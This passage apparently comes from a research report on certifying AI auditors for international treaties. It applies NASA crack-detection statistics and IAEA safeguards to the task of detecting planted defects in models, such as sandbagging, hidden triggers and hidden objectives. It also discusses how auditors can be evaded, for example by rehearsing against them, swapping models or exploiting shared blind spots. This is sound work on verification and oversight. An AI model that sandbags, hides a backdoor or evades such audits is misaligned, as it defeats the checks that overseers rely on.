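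The most obvious measure of strength is how often the model shows the planted behaviour. *AuditBench* measures this as the share of 50 scenarios in which the behaviour scores at least five out of ten. For a sandbagging model, strength could be the number of points it gains when unlocked. For a hidden trigger, it could be how often the trigger works, and the TrojAI report has a section on detecting triggers with low success rates. An examiner could vary the strength by training the model on fewer demonstrations or ending training sooner.

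None of these measures is as good as crack length. With 50 scenarios, a measured strength of 50% has a standard error of seven percentage points. Strength can also depend on the situation. One *AuditBench* model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. It may show this behaviour in most scenarios written to bring it out, but an auditor who never claims to work at Anthropic will not see it. A useful scale would have to combine the strength of a behaviour with the rarity of the situations that cause it.

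The method also assumes that stronger defects are easier to find, which may be false. In the sandbagging game, one model underperformed on many tasks and the other on only one. In the first phase, the auditors caught the narrow sandbagger and missed the broad one. The red team had expected that a model weak at everything might look less suspicious than one with a single odd gap. If that is true in general, breadth is a poor measure of a defect's strength, and a curve based on it could show detection falling as breadth increases.

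When the auditor only answers "defective" or "clean", fitting a curve takes more models, though it gives the examiner more information for the money. The AFGROW DTD Handbook recommends at least 60 cracks for such data, about twice the 29 needed at a single size, and at least twice as many uncracked sites as cracked ones. In an AI examination, that would mean 60 defective and 120 clean models, or 5,760 auditor hours at 32 hours per model.

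The 60 cracks also aren't equally informative. Those that every inspector finds or every inspector misses add little information about the curve, so the most useful ones lie between the sizes with a 10% and a 90% chance of detection. But the examiner can't know that range before testing the auditor. If the auditor finds every defect above a certain strength and misses every weaker one, the computer can't fit a curve, even though the result looks ideal. Erratic results can produce a curve in which the chance of detection falls as size increases, which AFGROW attributes to a poor choice of sizes or an inspection process out of control. For AI models, it could also mean that the chosen measure of strength is wrong.

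Saving copies of one model at different points in its training would be a cheap way to get many strengths of a defect. But sixty such copies would be so closely related that the curve would describe only the auditor's skill on that one defect.

### Using the strength of the auditor's suspicion

A trial can use fewer test models if the auditor reports a number instead of a verdict. A crack detector's voltage reading, for example, shows how far the signal exceeded the detection threshold, while a verdict shows only whether it did. For inspections with such a signal, the AFGROW DTD Handbook recommends at least 30 cracks to estimate a probability-of-detection curve, instead of 60.

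Koshti and colleagues go further for cases where NASA can't easily produce 29 specimens. Their limited-sample method needs only ten cracks of one target size, plus 40 measurements where there is no crack. The examiner calculates the average signal from the cracks and its standard deviation, then works out a level that at least 90% of such cracks should exceed, with 95% confidence:

crack level = average − k × standard deviation

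If the signals follow a normal distribution with a known average and spread, k is 1.28. If the examiner has to estimate both from the test cracks, k rises to 2.355 with ten cracks or 1.777 with 30. The same calculation for 40 uncracked measurements puts the level that at most 1% should exceed at 2.941 standard deviations above the average. The inspector passes if the crack level is higher than the uncracked level, and any threshold between the two works.

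In one of the guidebook's examples, ten simulated crack signals have an average of 92.4 and a standard deviation of 9.04, so the crack level is 71.1. The uncracked level is well below that, at about 20. In another example, the two levels are 265 and 255, and a slightly different sample could have reversed them. Koshti and colleagues simulated 500 demonstrations of an adequate inspection in a case like the second. About 30% failed with ten cracks and about 5% with 20. Good inspections therefore often fail when the sample is small and the signals from cracked and uncracked metal are close together.

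For an AI auditor, the signal could be its credence that a model is defective, converted to log odds so that it isn't limited to the range from 0 to 100%. Suppose ten defective models average log odds of 3 and 40 clean models average −3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The defective level is 3 − 2.355, or 0.645. For a 10% false-alarm rate the factor is 1.697, so the clean level is −3 + 1.697, or −1.303. Any threshold between these two levels, which correspond to credences of 66% and 21%, would satisfy both limits.

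This takes 50 models instead of 58, a small saving because 40 of the 50 are clean. The saving looks much larger if the states want a false-alarm rate below 1%. The clean level is then −0.059, still below the defective level, so 40 clean models are enough, whereas a count of verdicts would require 299.

NASA attaches conditions to this saving. The signals must be numbers that follow a normal distribution, directly or after a conversion such as taking logarithms. They must rise with crack size and must not hit the top or bottom of the instrument's scale. The cracks must be at least as hard to detect as real ones. A sample smaller than ten needs extra review. When the guidebook came out, each use also needed approval from NASA's technical authorities, because the method was not yet part of the agency's standard.

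The normal distribution is the hardest condition to meet. Ten signals are too few to check it, so Koshti and colleagues tell engineers to rely on the physics of the instrument and on larger data sets for similar cracks, neither of which AI auditing has. Auditors' credences may well fall into two groups, high when they have found the defect and low otherwise. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the two sandbagging models received credences of 93% and 25%.

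An auditor might give consistently high credences for 90% of defects but be unable to see the other 10%. Ten randomly chosen defects would include none of the invisible kind 35% of the time. In those cases, the credences will look tightly grouped, and the method will certify a miss rate well below 10% with supposedly 95% confidence. Counting verdicts on 29 models would lead to this mistake only 4.7% of the time, whatever the pattern of credences.

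An auditor also chooses its own credences, while a crack detector's voltage comes from an instrument. The auditor might report 99% for every model it flags, which would hit the top of the scale, or learn to spread its credences to suit the formula. NASA's guidebook recommends blind testing where practical and does not strictly require it for this method, but a rival should insist on it.

A measurement from a fixed procedure would be a better signal. One possibility is how fast a model learns the suspected behaviour under the retraining method of Kane and colleagues, since a hidden tendency should speed up that learning. The result depends strongly on the fraction of the model's parameters that is retrained, so the examiner would have to fix that fraction before the examination. The auditor also has to suspect the right behaviour. If researchers measured this learning speed on several hundred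 defective and clean models, they could find out whether it is normally distributed. If it is, later examiners might have good grounds for using only ten test models.

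## How reliable would an auditor have to be for a treaty?

Many of the calculations so far use an upper bound of 10% on the miss rate. That figure comes from NASA's rule for inspectors who look for cracks, and an AI treaty might need a much stricter limit or a looser one. The closest precedent is nuclear inspection, where an international body has to satisfy states that distrust one another and has set target probabilities for detecting cheating.

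### What nuclear inspectors aim for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It plans these inspections, called safeguards, around four numbers. The first is the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA's current safeguards glossary (2022) sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs further processing. The second is the detection time, which is how long inspectors have to notice a diversion. The third is the detection probability, the chance that they notice if a state diverts a significant quantity. The fourth is the false-alarm probability, the chance that their statistics show missing material when nobody has taken any.

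In 1983, the IAEA aimed for a detection probability of 90–95% and a false-alarm probability below 5%. Its 2022 glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common detection probabilities for planning, rather than a single target, and gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm probability.

Inspectors use the detection probability to decide how many items to measure:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is the number of items in store, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items a state would have to empty to get a significant quantity. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, so a state has to empty four. By this formula, inspectors need to measure 44 containers for a 90% chance of including an empty one, 16 for a 50% chance and 6 for a 20% chance. A single defective AI model may be enough to do the damage. D is then 1, and inspectors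 need to test 90 out of 100 models for a 90% chance of including the defective one.

The standard safeguards agreement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has none of these numbers and calls only for the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities". An advisory group of technical experts proposed values in 1977 after several years of work, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005). The IAEA presented its detection goals to its governing board in its safeguards report for that year. *Studies of Technical Criteria for the Application of IAEA Safeguards* (Shea, Tolchenkov and Hough, 1978) described a system of criteria that was still under development.

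The IAEA acknowledged that nobody can deduce such goals from physical or technical axioms, and that policy has to play a part. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the US State Department proposed similar goals two days before talks in Europe. The department gave ranges for detection and false-alarm probabilities, without any formal study to support them.

The 1977 values were provisional guidelines for planning, and the agency adjusts them to what its instruments can measure. In 1983, measurement uncertainty was about 1% of the material, which can exceed a significant quantity in a large plant. The agency therefore aimed only to detect the loss of up to five significant quantities at a few plants handling low-enriched uranium.

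Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, planned inspections of hypothetical plants that make reactor fuel, aiming for 95% detection and 5% false alarms. When a state hid a diversion of nuclear material partly in measurement error, the detection probability tended to fall below 95% unless the plant was small or the measurements were very good. In the largest plant, the error in the accounts had a standard deviation of about 1,780 kg of uranium, while a significant quantity was 2,500 kg. With those figures, a test of the accounts alone with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the loss of a significant quantity only 40% of the time. Raising this to 95% would require a threshold so low that 60% of honest accounts would set off an alarm.

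The American think tank FDD (2017) pointed out that the agency's guidelines still set minimum goals, but its annual safeguards report no longer shows whether inspectors met them. A rival in an AI agreement would probably want to see those results.

### What studies of AI agreements ask for

No known agreement lets states inspect one another's AI models, so there is no official reliability target for an AI auditor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on published research and 18 expert interviews to examine how states could check large-scale AI development. It proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification. Three use technology: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that record measurements such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies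 and interviews with staff.

The summary of their study describes the goal as verification that states could become confident in, but gives no detection probability or false-alarm rate. It does require the methods to work against a state determined to hide a violation, which is harder than finding defects that an examiner has picked at random.

An AI equivalent of the significant quantity would be the least serious defect that inspectors have to find. Negotiators may struggle to define it, since experts disagree even about plutonium. Cochran, who worked with the American environmental group NRDC, argued that the official values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower. In the store with 100 containers, a state would then need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to measure 90 containers instead of 44 for a 90% chance of detecting it. A threshold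 would be even harder to define for hidden objectives or trigger phrases, which can't be weighed.

### Why the miss rate is only one factor

Suppose an agreement covers 20 models, one of which violates it. Inspectors have time to audit ten, which they choose at random, and their auditor misses 10% of defects. They have a 50% chance of choosing the violating model, and the auditor then has a 90% chance of finding the defect, so they catch the violation 45% of the time.

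A perfect auditor would raise this only to 50%, while using the same imperfect auditor on all 20 models would raise it to 90%. The two states would therefore gain far more from ten extra audits than from testing the auditor on 270 more models to lower the bound on its miss rate from 10% to 1%.

Inspectors can also choose only from models they know about:

chance of catching the violation = chance that inspectors know of the model × chance that they select it × chance that the auditor finds the defect

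If the state has an even chance of keeping its violating model off the list, the 45% falls to 22.5%. Nuclear inspectors learned how much this chance of concealment matters. In 1983, the IAEA reported that it had found no diversion in twenty years of safeguards, but its inspectors had no right to search a country for unreported plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, as Cochran recounts, the world learned the extent of Iraq's secret weapons programme. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) describes how the war's aftermath highlighted the limits of the safeguards system.

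A cheating state will also look for the path with the lowest chance of detection. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues calculate this worst case for an invented enrichment plant with realistic figures. The plant has 1,800 uranium cylinders in three groups, and inspectors measure 137 of them. The state is least likely to be caught if it takes about 80% of a significant quantity from enriched uranium and 20% from depleted uranium. The enriched part fits in one cylinder, and inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have an 8.8% chance of noticing the theft. They have a 2.6% chance of noticing the depleted part is missing. Their chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.912 × 0.974, or 11.2%.

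In an AI agreement, a state might hide a defect from the auditor, leave a model off its declaration, or swap the model after the audit. If inspectors would catch a swap only 20% of the time, the state can limit its risk of being caught to 20% by swapping the model, even if the auditor never misses a defect.

### When repeated audits help

If three audits of the same model each miss 10% of defects, and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of defects escape all three. If every miss comes from a shared blind spot, the second and third audits catch nothing new, and 10% still escape. The IAEA draws the same distinction for measurements, where repetition averages out random error but cannot reduce a systematic error that stays the same each time.

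A partial blind spot does nearly as much harm as a complete one. Suppose 5% of defects are invisible to every auditor, and each auditor's total miss rate is 10%. Three audits then still miss about 5% of defects, fifty times the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent.

The states could test the three auditors together by giving them the same planted-defect models and counting a miss only when all three fail. This would directly measure the effect of shared blind spots. But it treats the three auditors as one, so showing that their joint miss rate is below 0.1% still takes 2,995 trials without a miss. Multiplying three separate miss rates of 10% gives 0.1% with far fewer trials, but it assumes that the auditors' misses are independent, which a rival has good reason to question.

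Three independent audits with a 10% false-alarm rate would also accuse 27% of clean models if any one alarm counted as an accusation.

### How low the miss rate must be to deter cheating

A treaty also aims to discourage violations, so the states might choose a miss rate by asking when cheating stops paying. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and escapes detection, and loses L if inspectors catch it. If the whole system misses the violation with probability m, the state's average return from cheating is

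m × G − (1 − m) × L

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when

m < L ÷ (G + L)

The miss rate has to be below 20% if the gain is four times the loss, and below 1% if the gain is 99 times the loss. How reliable the auditor must be therefore depends heavily on the stakes, and a state that believes a secret AI system would give it a decisive advantage might put G very high.

The limit applies to the whole system. If inspectors audit half of the 20 models with an auditor that misses 10% of defects, the system misses the violation 55% of the time. At that rate, it deters only a state whose gain is less than 82% of its loss. To deter a state that stands to gain four times its loss, inspectors have to audit 18 of the 20 models. With an auditor that misses only 1% of defects, they would still have to audit 17.

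This calculation leaves out a lot, including how to measure G and L. The glossary describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", though likely to rise with the agency's ability to detect. In 1983, the IAEA said that it could not know what risk a state perceives, and that states are reluctant to specify penalties in advance. A state that expects a mild response to a violation may put L close to zero, and then even an excellent auditor won't deter it.

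It also assumes that a state loses the gain when inspectors catch it. If the state keeps the gain, its average return is G − (1 − m) × L, and no auditor can deter it when G is larger than L. With AI, a state could easily keep the gain if it has already got what it wanted from the forbidden model before the audit ends. Cochran makes a similar criticism of nuclear safeguards. The agency estimated that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but the agency's goal at the time was to detect the diversion within a month.

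False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they punish states that comply. If a state loses as much from a false alarm on a clean model as from a true alarm on a defective one, the limit on the miss rate is multiplied by one minus the false-alarm rate. When the gain from an undetected violation is four times that loss, a 10% false-alarm rate lowers the limit from 20% to 18%.

Repeated audits may make a violation harder to hide. If a state has to hide its violating model for four years, and inspectors audit a fresh random half of the 20 models each year, an auditor with a 10% miss rate would leave the state a 9% chance of escaping if its errors are independent. The chance rises to 16% if the misses come entirely from a blind spot. Some states could also leave a treaty instead of cheating. The 1983 account pointed out that a state determined to get nuclear weapons could openly leave the Non-Proliferation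 Treaty at three months' notice, and that safeguards should make this preferable to secret diversion. A treaty with an exit clause therefore has to offset only the advantage that cheating in secret has over leaving openly.

### What a verdict means when violations are rare

Suppose 5% of models violate an agreement, and the auditor has a 10% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 models, the average results are:

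| | Alarm | Clearance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violating models** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Compliant models** | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The auditor raises 140 alarms, of which only 45 (32%) are correct. It clears 860 models, of which 5 (0.6%) are in violation. It is right about 90% of both violating and compliant models, but because 950 models are compliant and only 50 are not, false alarms outnumber true ones by about two to one.

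Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would make 83% of alarms correct. If the miss rate were reduced to 1% instead, the share of correct alarms would barely rise, to 34%, but only 0.06% of clearances would be wrong. A state that wants to act on alarms should therefore care about false alarms at least as much as the state under audit does.

Violations could be rarer than 5%. The IAEA has written that deterrence is relevant in "very few cases, if any". If 1% of models violate the agreement, only 8% of alarms are right. However, the rival may not accept that violations are rare. If it thinks a particular model has a 50% chance of violating the agreement, 90% of alarms on such models are right and 10% of clearances are wrong. The 0.6% figure is low mostly because it assumes that the other state is probably honest.

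False alarms also accumulate. With a 5% false-alarm rate, fifty audits of clean models have a 92% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^50). Even at a 1% rate, the chance is 39%. A treaty that treated every alarm as proof of cheating would probably lead to a dispute between honest states.

Nuclear inspectors avoid this by investigating each anomaly. The IAEA explained that it used the 5% only to decide how many samples to take, and that these investigations made its real false-alarm rate far lower. In 1982 it carried out almost 1,700 inspections. It found numerous anomalies every year and resolved all of them, usually by tracing them to causes such as printing errors, measurement errors or faulty instruments.

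An AI agreement could have a second team audit every model that the first team flags. In the example with 1,000 models, if the second team has the same error rates and its errors are independent, 81% of the models that both teams flag are defective. However, the miss rate rises to 19%, because both teams now have to find the defect. A second team helps less if clean models with odd behaviour seem defective to every team, as happened in several of the blind audits. A second audit also needs the audited state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

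### How far a pass mark is from what a treaty needs

The next table shows each deterrence limit and the number of flawless trials needed to support it at 95% confidence. The last column assumes that one in 20 violating models is not selected.

| Gain from cheating, as a multiple of the loss | Limit on the system's miss rate | Flawless trials if inspectors audit every model | Flawless trials if they audit 19 in 20 |
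|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 14 | 18 |
| 9 | 10% | 29 | 56 |
| 19 | 5% | 59 | Impossible |
| 99 | 1% | 299 | Impossible |
| 999 | 0.1% | 2,995 | Impossible |

In the last three rows, the models not selected for audit account for all the allowed misses, so even a perfect auditor would not be enough.

NASA's 29 trials are therefore a sensible pass mark when inspectors audit everything and a cheater stands to gain less than nine times what it would lose if caught. If the gain is 99 times the loss, the examiner needs 299 test models, about ten times as many. A state could probably afford the $1.6 million estimated earlier, but it might not find 299 defects different enough to count as independent trials.

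The limit on false alarms can be even stricter. To keep the chance of any false accusation in fifty clean audits below 5%, each audit needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Showing this directly would take about 2,900 clean models with no false alarms. Investigating each alarm before making an accusation takes much less work.

The blind audits run so far are much further from these numbers. Their lowest upper bound on a miss rate is 63%, and if the true rate were that high, audits would deter only a state whose gain from cheating is less than 58% of its loss from being caught.

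### Is a modest auditor worth certifying?

A sceptic could conclude that certification is useless, or even harmful if it leads the rival to lower its guard. Cochran takes a comparable view of nuclear safeguards. He thinks inspectors cannot give timely warning, so he argues that states without nuclear weapons should not be allowed enrichment plants or sizeable reprocessing plants. The equivalent for AI would be to ban the most dangerous kinds of model instead of auditing them, but inspectors would still have to check that nobody has built such a model in secret.

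The opposing view is that a treaty doesn't have to rely on a single check. The IAEA used this argument to defend its goal of five significant quantities at some plants. A state that diverts low-enriched uranium still has to enrich it further or put it in a reactor to make plutonium, and each step gives inspectors another chance to detect the violation. Similarly, an auditor with a 10% miss rate could be one of several checks. If whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would each reveal 30% of violations, independently of the audit and of each other, the combined miss rate would be 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 4.9%. That would deter a state whose gain from cheating is 19 times its loss if caught, compared with nine times for the auditor alone.

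However, several of the layers that Baker and colleagues propose may depend on the same auditor. Chip features, network devices and sensors can help establish which model a state trained and used, but somebody still has to test that model for hidden defects. If the auditor can't detect a certain kind of defect, confirming the model's identity three times won't reveal it. Only the layers that rely on people could expose such a defect without a test, for example if an engineer reports having planted it. Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of all three layers that rely on people as unclear, and they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. There is also no reliable way to calculate how likely the combined layers are to detect a violation. In 1983, the agency had no method for calculating the overall detection probability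 for a plant where it used both accounting and surveillance.

The sceptic's comparison is also too harsh in one respect. The upper bound tells the rival which miss rates it can rule out, but deterrence depends on the miss rate the cheating state expects. A state that starts with a uniform prior and sees an auditor find all 29 defects in 29 models should expect an average miss rate of 1 in 31, or 3.2%. At that rate, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 30 times the loss. A pass on 29 models can therefore deter a state from cheating even when it is too weak to reassure the rival.

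That advantage disappears if the state can rehearse by trying published auditing tools on models with many different defects. It could then find the defects the auditor is worst at detecting, where the miss rate may be close to 100%. The rival can make rehearsal harder by keeping some of the auditor's methods secret and changing them between audits, but every change makes the auditor's examination results a less reliable guide to its current performance.

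The case for layers is strongest when the stakes are moderate, inspectors can audit nearly every model and other evidence can expose the same violation. It is weakest when a single hidden defect could give a state a decisive advantage and only the auditor could find it. When the stakes are that high, passing a test on 29 models might qualify an auditor to join an inspection, but a rival state would be unwise to accept the auditor's clearance of a model without other evidence.
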